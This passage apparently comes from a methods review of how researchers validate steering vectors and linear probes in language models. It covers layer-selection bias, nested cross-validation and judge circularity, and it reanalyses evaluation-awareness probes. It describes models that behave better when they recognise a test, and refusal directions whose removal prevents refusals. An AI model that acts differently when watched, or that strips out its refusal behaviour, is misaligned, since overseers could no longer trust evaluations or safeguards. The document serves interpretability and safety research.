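| Item (one contrast pair) | Template, framing prompt, behaviour mode, dataset | The direction works on more items of the same kind |
| Template | Framing prompt, behaviour mode, dataset | It works on items built in another way |
| Framing prompt | Behaviour mode, dataset | It works under another wording of the instruction |
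| Behaviour mode | Source and format of the texts | It works on a form of the behaviour that it was not built from |
| Dataset | The researchers' idea of the behaviour | It works on texts from another source |

If every pair uses the same two instructions, withholding an item tests very little, because leave-one-out then gives an unbiased estimate of a shift that includes the effect of the instructions' wording. The noise may also have been small already: Noël found that, with the wording fixed, a single item almost reproduces the direction from the full set. Leaving out one mode at a time is a much harder test, and a direction that works for fabrication may fail on omission.

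Passing a higher rung does not always mean passing the lower ones. A new dataset may contain only lies of the familiar kind, so success on another dataset does not imply success on another behaviour mode. Splitting the data also cannot remove what the examples already had in common. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, points out that a split makes the test data independent only of the processing that follows it, not of how the data were produced. If one person wrote every example, the training and test examples all reflect that person's idea of deception.

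What to withhold depends on the claim. Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new when the system is in use and withholding that. A classifier for one patient's future recordings can be trained on that patient's earlier ones, but a classifier for new patients should be tested on patients left out of training. Likewise, a researcher who only wants to score answers under one fixed instruction can withhold items, but a test of a monitor for deception in ordinary conversations should withhold whole wordings and kinds of lies, because the monitor will be used on some that were absent from the contrast pairs.

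Holding out larger units also means fewer tests. A dataset with hundreds of items but only three behaviour modes allows only three tests, however many examples each mode contains. The separate results are then more useful than their average. Another invented example in the guide has 600 examinations from three medical centres. Mixing the centres gives 93% accuracy. Holding out one centre at a time gives 89%, 80% and 61%, and the average of 77% doesn't show how much the centres differ.

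### Choosing a layer uses the data again

Suppose a researcher computes a direction at every layer, tests each one on held-out pairs and reports the best result. The researcher has used those pairs to choose the layer, so they are no longer held out with respect to that choice.

Suppose that a direction carries no information and that n positive and n negative examples, none of them used to build it, serve as the test. Its AUROC averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of

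√((2n + 1) / (12n²)),

which is about 0.041 for 100 examples per class. If the researcher tests ten independent layers and ignores the sign, the best AUROC is on average 1.88 standard deviations from 0.5. That puts it near 0.58. The table gives the average best result for other cases.

| Examples per class | One layer | Best of 10 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
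| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Even a single layer averages more than 0.5 here, because ignoring the sign turns every result below 0.5 into one above it.

Neighbouring layers are not independent, since each adds an update to the same running sum. Noël estimated the effective number of independent layers in each of fifteen models that Chaudhary and colleagues had scored for evaluation awareness in 2025, and got between 4 and 44.5. For the median model, choosing the best layer could by itself account for 30% of the reported score's distance from 0.5. Correcting for this only lowered the correlation between model size and score from 0.60 to 0.56, so the claim that larger models score higher still held.

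The effect can be much smaller when the signal is strong and many layers perform about equally well. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the best layer's accuracy, averaged by task, was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy of layers chosen without the test data. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on one held-out split and reported its results on another, and this did not substantially change their findings.

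The choice of layer distorts results more when the test is meant to involve a change of conditions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much AUROC probes trained on textbook-style medical text lost on other styles of writing. The loss averaged 0.095 when each style had its own best layer, and 0.080 when each language model had the one layer that was best across all the styles. When the layer was chosen using only textbook text, the loss was 0.160. The 0.160 figure is the relevant one for a probe that will be used on unfamiliar text, because that text isn't available when the layer is chosen.

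The problem grows with the number of options to choose from. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 60 randomly labelled examples, each with 10,000 random features. Selecting the most promising features using all the labels before cross-validating the classifier gives 93.3% accuracy, while selecting them within each training set gives 51.7%. These figures again come from a teaching example, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues got much the same result when they replaced their brain scans with random numbers.

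### Nested selection

As in brain imaging, the remedy is to repeat the selection without the test unit, which takes two loops. The outer loop sets aside one unit, such as a template with all its pairs. Within the remaining data, the inner loop leaves out one template at a time, computes a direction at every layer from the rest, and records how well each layer does on the template left out. The researcher picks the layer with the best inner result, recomputes its direction from all the data except the outer unit, and tests it once on that unit. The process then repeats with another outer unit. Any other choice based on results, such as the type of direction or a penalty, also belongs in the inner loop.

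*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used this design to predict whether a model's code would pass its tests, based on the model's activations before it wrote anything. The study made 50 outer splits of 444 programming tasks, and in each split the inner loop chose one of the last eight of the model's 36 layers. It chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and each of the other five at least twice. The AUROC on the outer test sets was 0.88.

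That number measures the procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a classifier, not the classifier at layer 30. The spread of chosen layers also shows that the data do little to determine which layer is best, although the prediction is stable. Noël found the same instability in published scores for evaluation awareness, where resampling the items moved the peak across 26% of the layers at the median and 83% in the worst case. A claim that a model represents something at a particular depth needs more support than the location of a peak.

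If the selected layer differs between outer units, the projections are on different scales and should not be pooled into one AUROC. It is safer to compare positive and negative examples only within the same outer unit. Austin and colleagues found that rescaling each fold's predictions afterwards to fix this can inflate results. With a nearest-neighbour classifier on random data, rescaling produced AUROCs above 0.8 when the classes were very unbalanced.

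The inner and outer loops must hold out the same kind of unit. If the outer loop holds out whole templates but the inner loop puts examples from the same template on both sides of a split, the inner loop will favour layers where template wording helps most. The outer score is still valid, but for a badly chosen layer. The outer loop must also keep the classes balanced, because distributional bias persists in nested designs whose outer loop leaves out single examples.

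Nesting is unnecessary if the researcher fixes the layer before seeing any results, or if there is a separate test set. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, keeping pairs together, and then tests the probes on other datasets. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) likewise selects the layer, the way of combining tokens and the penalty by grouped cross-validation before scoring 152 separate code samples.

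A separate test set stays separate only as long as its results do not influence later decisions. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if someone tries 50 methods, each with a true accuracy of 86%, on the same 200 test examples, the best is expected to score 91.2%, assuming the methods' errors are independent. Rewriting the framing prompts until the held-out score improves is the same kind of search, and nested selection cannot correct for it because the rewriting happens outside both loops. After such rewriting, the researcher needs new test examples.

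## How do published papers check their directions?

The best-known papers on behavioural directions all report some test on separate data. Testing on the same examples used to compute the direction is therefore probably not the most important form of circular validation. The papers differ more in how closely the test data resemble those examples, how the researchers chose the layer and strength, and who or what judged whether an example shows the behaviour.

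### Early steering papers

Activation addition, the forerunner of CAA, needs only one pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a model's activations while it continued other texts. A direction computed from one pair always separates that pair, and there is no other pair to test it on, so all the evidence has to come from how the vector affects the model on other text.

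Adding a vector for weddings helped GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, predict wedding-related sentences from web pages. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by 12.5% on these sentences, compared with 0.6% on unrelated ones. The love–hate vector lowered the toxicity of text from another model, OPT, from 0.134 to 0.112 on an automatic scale. As a control, Turner and colleagues tested random vectors of the same length as their anger–calm vector and saw little effect on the text. At ten times that length, the strength they had used for anger, the random vectors changed the text but left it coherent.

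It is harder to judge how much the choice of prompts contributed. Turner and colleagues say they "iterated over contrast pairs to get these to work". They searched over layers and strengths, published 11 of the 12 demonstrations they had considered, and showed the most striking of the first three outputs for each. When they tried five of these pairs on Llama-1-13B, three failed, including the anger vector. The settings may not have suited a different model, but keeping pairs that happened to work on one model is also likely to produce failures like these.

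*Inference-Time Intervention* used conventional two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a classifier on the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention step) and ranked the heads by validation accuracy. They then shifted the activations of the best heads in the direction from the mean for false answers to the mean for true answers. They found these directions on one half of the questions and scored the model's answers on the other half.

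The researchers also ran random directions through the same procedure, using the best strength for each type of direction. The combined score for truthful and informative answers was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions and 42.3% with the difference of means. They then applied the directions and settings to three other benchmarks without further tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

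Choosing heads by validation accuracy inflates the best head's score, but not by much here. The best head scored 83.3%, whereas the best of 1,024 uninformative heads (the number of heads in LLaMA-7B) would score about 55% on a validation set of about 1,200 answers.

Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair with hundreds of multiple-choice pairs. They tested each vector on 50 held-out questions in the same format, and used those same questions to choose the layer, by steering at every layer and comparing the effects. The questions were therefore not held out from the choice of layer, which can inflate the reported effect at the best layer. This bias is probably small, because the effects for all seven behaviours peaked at similar layers, which would be unlikely if the peaks were due to noise.

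A vector could also fail on the held-out questions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60. Later studies of CAA found more such failures on individual examples.

### Choosing a direction by its effect

To find a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed differences between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate validation prompts, where removing it had to prevent refusals and adding it had to cause them. Then they tested it on further prompts.

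Because the search used the validation prompts to choose a direction, success on those prompts would be little evidence that the direction works. The further prompts played no part in the choice, so they are a better test. However, the procedure cannot establish that refusal has only one direction, because it always returns a single direction, even if several candidates would have worked.

Later work has questioned whether a direction is enough. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats refusal as a direction plus a reference point to measure from. CAA adds the same amount of a vector whether or not the model was already about to refuse, so a given multiplier can produce different behaviour in different contexts. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also interpret some of their results as consistent with harm and refusal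 lying along different axes.

### AxBench and the word-count baseline

Most of these papers studied a handful of behaviours. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from descriptions of features in the models and are mostly narrower than honesty or sycophancy. For each concept, *AxBench* computed directions from 144 examples, half of them containing the concept, and tested those directions on about 72 new examples.

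The test includes *hard negatives*, texts that use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For example, a direction for river banks should give a low score to a text about savings banks. Hard negatives do not appear in the training data, so a direction that tracks only the word will do badly on them.

The hard negatives also reduce the risk of mistaking a writing style for the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples containing the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ordinary negatives, so a direction that tracked GPT-4o-mini's style would separate the training examples without representing any concept. It would fail on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini also wrote, but could still score well overall. If a third of the test negatives were hard, a direction that detected only style, and did so perfectly, would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

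| Method | Detection (mean AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking a language model / prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |

The difference of means had the highest average for detection, though its lead over the classifier was not statistically significant. The word-count baseline, a logistic regression on the text's words that uses no activations, scored 0.914. An AUROC of 0.94 on this test is therefore only slightly better than vocabulary alone can achieve, and it is weaker evidence that the directions represent concepts than it would seem without the baseline. The gap was narrower still at the later layer of Gemma-2-9B, where the difference of means scored 0.921 and word counts scored 0.912.

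The low score for the principal component may not apply to *Representation Engineering*, where the method comes from. Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, so many of their differences were between two examples of the same class and contained no shift due to the concept. *Representation Engineering* built its honesty direction from matched pairs.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues generated responses to ten new instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five. A language model judged how far each response contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Even with this tuning, the difference-of-means direction scored about a quarter as high as a written prompt.

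Detection scores were a poor predictor of steering scores. The classifier detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. The benchmark also included sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many candidate features without using labels. Choosing the feature with the best training AUROC raised test AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for image models, where standard classification measures did not reliably predict the side effects of removing a concept.

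In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later selected and labelled autoencoder features with a different supervised procedure and came close to the benchmark score of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The original result for autoencoders therefore depended partly on how Wu and colleagues had picked the features.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network that uses a written description of the concept to compute a separate change for each token. It is the first learned method to outperform prompting consistently on AxBench. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored 1.015 in the smaller Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.762, and 1.113 in the larger, where prompting scored 1.091.

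Testing on held-out concepts can be much harder than testing on held-out instructions. HyperSteer, an earlier method that also starts from a description, scored 0.742 in the smaller model on concepts from its training data, but 0.608 on new concepts. This test cannot be used on a difference of means, because that method needs examples of every concept.

### Reasoning behaviours and personas

Venhoff and colleagues used the difference of means to find directions for behaviours that unfold over a whole response, such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. They generated 500 reasoning chains and had GPT-4o label the passages. On the same chains, they estimated how much adding each layer's vector would change the model's next-token predictions, and picked the layer with the largest effect, excluding early layers whose vectors mostly reflected particular tokens. This criterion counts any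 change in the predictions, so it doesn't specifically favour layers where the vector produces the intended behaviour. The main test was steering on 50 unseen tasks, where adding the vectors made the behaviours more frequent and subtracting them made the behaviours rarer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, directions for traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". A model answers questions under two instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it. A second model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass both thresholds are included in the mean activations.

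Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted this method to a model's early training, when it cannot yet follow instructions, by describing a fictional character with the trait. They used 20 questions with five phrasings of the persona for extraction, and 20 different questions without any persona for testing. They took the layer from earlier work, kept the steering strength fixed for each persona and model throughout training, and ran random and shuffled controls. Vectors from the first 0.22% of training already steered the model. Some early vectors could steer the finished chat model even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3.

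*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) computed vectors for altruism and forgiveness from answers to moral dilemmas and tested them in economic games, such as the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the approach to 53 traits in two models.

### The designs side by side

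The last column of the table gives the highest rung of the ladder of withheld units that each study reached.

| Study | Direction built from | Tested on | Choice of layer and strength | Null or other comparison | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | One pair of prompts | Web text, toxic prompts, film reviews | Grid search | Random vectors of equal length | Dataset |
| *Inference-Time Intervention* | True and false answers in TruthfulQA | Other half of TruthfulQA; three more benchmarks | Heads by validation accuracy; strength by a sweep on 81 questions | Random directions at their best strength | Dataset |
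| *Representation Engineering* (honesty) | True statements after "honest" and "dishonest" instructions | New statements after the same instructions | Middle layers, which read best | Other extraction methods | Item |
| Marks and Tegmark | Simple true and false statements | Other topics; negated statements | Layers located by swapping activations | Direction from likely and unlikely text | Dataset |
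| Panickssery and colleagues | Multiple-choice pairs | 50 new questions; open-ended questions | Layer by effect on the 50 test questions; strength limited to preserve text quality | System prompts, fine-tuning | Template |
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful and harmless instructions | Instructions from other collections | Best effect on validation prompts | Unmodified model, other jailbreaks | Dataset |
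| Wu and colleagues | 144 responses per concept | New responses with hard negatives; new instructions | Layers fixed beforehand; strength on separate instructions | Word counts, prompting | Template |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Labelled passages from 500 reasoning chains | 50 new tasks | Layer by estimated effect on the same chains; length set to the average activation | Unsteered model | Item |
| Sun and Zhang | Filtered answers to 50 dilemmas | Games | Layer with stable effects; strengths that keep the text coherent | Unsteered model, instructions | Template |
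| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Filtered answers to 20 questions | 20 new questions without a persona | Layer from earlier work; fixed strength | Random and shuffled controls | Framing prompt |

The table covers ten prominent studies, not a representative sample of the field, so it cannot show how common each practice is. A study on a higher rung is not necessarily better, since a small effect on a new dataset may be less convincing than a large effect on new items. The rungs also mean different things for reading and steering. When researchers steer a model on neutral questions, the test contains no framing prompt that could produce the result, but the vector may still carry the effect of the instruction used to create it.

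As the column on layer and strength shows, the papers differ most in how carefully they chose these settings. Wu and colleagues used the layers for which sparse autoencoders existed, so they had no choice of layer, and they tuned the strength on instructions that they did not use for testing. Panickssery and colleagues tuned on the test questions themselves. Sun and Zhang used layer 20 because it gave stable and interpretable effects, but that reason does not show how many layers they tried or on which prompts. When Zeng and colleagues classified single traits, they averaged the steering gain over all the layers they tested, which is a simple way to avoid favouring the best layer.

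### Plots of the construction examples

Before steering, Panickssery and colleagues plot the activations of the contrastive dataset for each behaviour. In the refusal plot, groups emerge between layers 9 and 10. The plot shows the same examples that they use to compute the vector.

Such a plot is less circular than a projection onto the difference of means, because its axes are the first two principal components of the activations, which are found without labels. If someone shuffled the labels, the colours would mix. The plot at layer 10 is therefore evidence that the two sets of examples differ. But it doesn't separately support the vector, which measures that same difference.

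The plots are weaker evidence of where in the network the behaviour arises, because two components show only the largest sources of variation. A difference that stays the same size across layers will be hidden at a layer where the activations vary a lot for other reasons, and will appear at the next layer if that other variation shrinks. For most behaviours, the grouping appears about a third of the way through the network, and Panickssery and colleagues take this as a sign that higher-level representations exist from there on. Their layer sweep is better evidence that the middle layers play a role, because it measures a change in the model's answers to questions that were not used to compute the vector.

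A direction can be useful even if it doesn't produce a clean plot. *Inference-Time Intervention* plotted true and false answers along the best head's direction, and they overlapped heavily. The direction's 83.3% accuracy on validation data is more informative than how cleanly the plot separates the answers.

### New items from the old template

The 50 test questions for CAA are new, but like the construction questions, they give two options and take a letter as the answer. A vector could shift the choice between letters without affecting ordinary conversation. Panickssery and colleagues therefore also steered the model on open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. They wrote new questions for sycophancy, and for the other behaviours they removed the answer options from held-out items.

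Their comparison with fine-tuning shows why this second test was necessary. They trained the model directly on the multiple-choice answers, and it reached high accuracy on the 50 held-out questions. For sycophancy, however, this training had no corresponding effect on open-ended answers, while the steering vector did. Testing only on held-out questions in the same multiple-choice format would have suggested that fine-tuning had worked.

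A shared template is not always harmful. For some concepts, Zou and colleagues put every text in the same template. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives its general form, which asks the model to consider the amount of some concept in a text and stops just before the answer. When positive and negative texts share a template, subtracting one mean from the other removes whatever the template adds equally to both. Even so, the direction may work only when someone asks about the concept in this way. For honesty, the two classes had different instructions, so the effect of the wording does not cancel.

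Sun and Zhang's reading test has a similar limitation. They placed encouragements to be altruistic or selfish before each game and found that the altruistic ones produced higher projections onto the altruism vector. The games were new, but the vector also came from responses to altruistic and non-altruistic instructions, so the result could reflect either altruism or the presence of an altruistic instruction. Sun and Zhang also found that projections under selfish instructions were about the same as those under no instruction, which fits the second explanation. They suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that selfishness may not be the opposite end of the altruism direction.

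AxBench generates its training and test sets with the same procedure and the same two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, though the sets don't share a template. The hard negatives usefully limit how much a method can gain from this shared source, and the word-count baseline helps measure that gain.

### Examples filtered by a judge

Because a model instructed to be altruistic may not give an altruistic answer, Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate how altruistic each answer was. They kept a pair only if the answer to the altruistic instruction scored at least 50 and the answer to the other instruction scored below 50. They computed the vector from these pairs, used it to steer the model in the games, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate the results on the same scale.

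The two stages use the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, although they share no examples and the games differ greatly from the dilemmas. Suppose the judge gives higher ratings to answers with a warm tone, regardless of what the speaker decides to do. The filter will then favour pairs that differ in warmth, and the vector will contain a shift towards warmth. Steering will make the answers warmer, and the judge will rate them as more altruistic. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this "potential circularity" and recommend human ratings or another judge.

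The size of the problem depends on how much the filter discards. In a simple model, a rating is the sum of real altruism and tone, which vary independently and equally among answers to the same instruction. If half of the answers on each side pass, the retained positive and negative answers will differ in average tone by 1.1 standard deviations, even if the instructions had no effect on tone. If 95% pass, the difference is only about 0.15. A paper that filters its examples should therefore report the share it kept.

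Dropping the filter would not be a good solution. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the filter "required" for obtaining a meaningful direction, particularly early in training, when many outputs are incoherent. It makes the label depend on what the model wrote as well as on the instruction, which brings the label closer to the behaviour the direction is supposed to represent. The problem arises when the judge used for filtering also evaluates whether steering succeeded.

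The games avoid this problem because they provide a measure that does not depend on the judge's taste. In the Dictator Game, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 with the altruism vector at strength 3. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the amounts from the responses, but a preference about tone is unlikely to affect how it identifies a number. The amounts are therefore much better evidence for the vector than the ratings are.

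The ratings can also be misleading. In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay someone after causing them to lose $100. Increasing the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only 50%.

In several games, stronger steering raised the judge's forgiveness rating but made the model's choices less forgiving, so a study that used only the judge would have wrongly concluded that the steering worked. In a Trust Game where the other player had previously betrayed the model, for example, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around $30.

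Using a second judge is an easier check. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between GPT-4.1-mini's ratings and human ones, and repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek, a model from another company. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but it was also one of the two models under study. To separate the quality of the judge from any bias towards its own text, they had both gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini rate outputs from a third model. The two judges gave similar curves for all three traits tested. This makes it less likely that the results come from a peculiarity of one judge, but two language models may well share a bias towards certain rhetoric, and agreement between them cannot rule that out.

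The same overlap occurs without an explicit filter. Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label the passages that define each reasoning behaviour and to annotate the reasoning chains in their experiments. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and, according to Jin and colleagues, also scores the steered responses.

Filtering can also make a direction seem not to exist when the model has only refused to write the examples needed to extract it. When Zeng and colleagues tried to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write any evil answers, so they had nothing to average. By their definition, this made the trait "intractable" in that model. But when they added an evil vector from a fine-tuned variant to the original model, it had an effect, and the remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning.

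## Does the direction follow the behaviour or the wording of the prompt?

If every positive example carries one instruction and every negative example carries another, testing on new items cannot show whether the direction follows the behaviour or the instruction. A researcher can find out by rewording only the instructions and comparing the resulting directions. Noël did this for *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Researchers want to detect this ability because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use.

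### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Noël wrote six framing prompts that describe an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a trial that human supervisors watch live. Six others describe ordinary use, such as a private chat or an agent halfway through a user's job. The task text inside each framing was identical to the byte. Combining every evaluation framing with every deployment framing gives 36 contrasts, and so 36 difference-of-means directions for each of ten models:

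dᵢⱼ = eᵢ − pⱼ,

where eᵢ is the mean activation under evaluation framing i and pⱼ is the mean activation under deployment framing j.

Directions from the same two framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Directions from different framing pairs averaged only 0.37, or about 68 degrees apart. That average includes pairs that have one framing in common and so share eᵢ or pⱼ. In Noël's breakdown, 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all 36, 40% depends on the evaluation framing and 32% on the deployment framing. These shares imply a similarity of about 0.27 between directions with no framing in common. Even the common part may not be evaluation awareness, since the six evaluation prompts may share vocabulary or tone.

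Noël averaged activations over the whole prompt, including the words of the framing. This does not explain the disagreement between framings, because the similarity across them was also low (0.35) at the last token alone.

A direction can easily look stable when all its items share a wording, as the figure of 0.9995 shows. In a published contrast set with varied wording, a direction from a single item had a similarity of only 0.14 with the direction from the full set, though directions from two halves of the set had a similarity of 0.93.

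### The wording can reverse a trend

Two earlier studies disagree about whether larger models are more aware of evaluation. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, scored 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness rises steadily with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, scored 11 models and found no such trend. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as model size increased.

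Both studies tested their directions on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark of what models know about their own circumstances. Half of the prompts are labelled "evaluation" and half "deployment". A model's score is how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the best layer.

Noël calculated this score for four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with each of the 36 contrasts. The table shows three of these contrasts, all with the same evaluation framing, a monitored trial. The last column gives the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

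| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Over all 36 contrasts, the correlation ran from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones.

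That range is not strong evidence by itself. With only four models, noise makes every correlation between −1 and 1 equally likely, so 36 random draws would cover about the same range. Noël therefore divided the test prompts into halves and calculated each contrast's trend on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller number of prompts. Each wording's trend is therefore repeatable on these four models, rather than an accident of which prompts were in the test.

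The same thing happened in two other model families. Depending on the contrast, the correlation between model size and awareness ranged from −0.62 to nearly +1 over six sizes of Qwen3, and from −0.84 to nearly +1 over four sizes of OLMo-2. Most of the correlations were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2), so a researcher who tried a single contrast would usually find that awareness rises with size, but could also find the opposite.

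Someone could object that Noël wrote unusually varied framings and then measured their variety. Noël replies that both published correlations lie within the range of the 36. This reply is weak because that range, from −0.99 to +0.94, covers 96% of all possible correlations. Stronger replies are that the published method has no rule for choosing a framing, and that the three deployment framings in the table all describe common uses of a language model.

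### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël measured how much the wording matters using generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that splits the variation in a score among its sources. Here a score depends on the model, the wording, the set of test prompts, and how these combine. The model's own share of the variation comes from some models scoring higher than others on average across wordings. An *interaction* between model and wording means that the models' ranking changes with the wording. The table shows this clearly, since a different model scores highest in each row.

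The model alone accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and wording accounted for about 47 times as much, judging by Noël's figures. Across the 36 contrasts, the smallest model ranked first 11 times and the largest 14 times.

Averaging over several wordings or more test prompts reduces the error in a comparison between models. With k wordings and n blocks of test prompts, the reliability of the comparison is

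V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × wording)/k + V(model × prompts)/n + V(rest)/(kn)],

where V is the variance from each source. It runs from 0, when the scores contain no repeatable difference between models, to 1, when they contain nothing else. By convention, 0.80 is acceptable.

With one wording, as in the published studies, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because the large interaction term is not divided by n, the number of test prompts. With unlimited wordings, reliability would rise to 0.54, and the remaining error would come from the test prompts.

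Noël recommends about nine wordings, although on these measurements no number of wordings would reach a reliability of 0.80. The recommendation assumes that models truly differ as much as they appear to from the published scores. A reliability of 0.80 requires the error to be at most a quarter of the variance between models. If we ignore the test prompts, nine wordings are enough when the interaction is at most 2.25 times that variance. For OLMo-2, where the measured differences between models were larger, the same formula gave ten wordings without any such assumption. Treating the evaluation and deployment framings as separate choices raises the requirement to 56 evaluation framings.

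The exact percentages are uncertain because the main analysis compares only four models from one family. The model's share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and reliability with a single wording was at most 0.26. But in all three families, the interaction between model and wording accounted for a larger share than the model alone.

Details of the code can matter as much as the wording. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differed in choices such as which layers and tokens to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point, a change in the line-ending characters reversed the sign of a main result.

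### What word counts and null directions can do

Another problem is that the two sets of test prompts differ in wording. The "evaluation" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that used only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, and prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated evaluation, while "write" and "me" indicated deployment.

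The word-count classifier's higher score means that a direction can do well on this test by responding to multiple-choice format. It does not show that word counts predict the behaviour better than activations do, because the classifier learned from labelled test prompts, while the directions came from other data.

Even a random direction does fairly well. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' mean activations and tr Σ the total variance within a class. Along a random direction, the expected squared gap between the classes, relative to their spread, is about

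‖δ‖² / tr Σ.

When the classes differ as much as multiple-choice questions and chat messages do, this ratio is large enough that a random direction separates them better than chance. Noël's formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer, and the measured average was 0.60. Choosing the best layer and ignoring the sign raises the score further.

Noël took the contrast pairs that Manek had released and made 200 null directions for each model by randomly flipping the signs of the pairs' differences. These null directions scored between 70% and 116% of Manek's published values. In the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, the published AUROC was 0.711, and the null directions averaged 0.648 with the text as a system message and 0.706 with it as a user message. Manek's released code contains both arrangements and doesn't record which one produced the published numbers. In the 7-billion-parameter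 model, the published AUROC was 0.690, below the null averages of 0.720 and 0.703. None of the four models tested beat its null directions by two standard deviations under both arrangements.

This doesn't show that the models lack a representation of being tested. A direction that tracked evaluation could get the same score on this test set as one that tracked format.

Refusal directions have a similar problem. Word counts also separated the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used, with a score of 0.993. Across 11 combinations of model and concept, covering refusal and evaluation awareness, only three directions beat their null by two standard deviations. The refusal scores were near the maximum, though, so those directions had little room to beat their null. Arditi and colleagues also relied mainly on whether their direction changed refusals, so this result is only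 weak evidence against their main finding.

### The two published claims after reanalysis

The rise with model size that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remains after Noël's correction for choosing the best layer. Noël did not run the stricter sign-randomised control, which would have required the original contrast pairs and new activations from all 15 models.

Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen models from their main analysis, partly because of reports that benchmark data had leaked into the models' training. Small Qwen models scored unusually high in their results. In Noël's experiment, small Qwen models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 contrasts. Leaked test prompts should raise a model's score whatever the wording, so this pattern alone is poor evidence of a leak.

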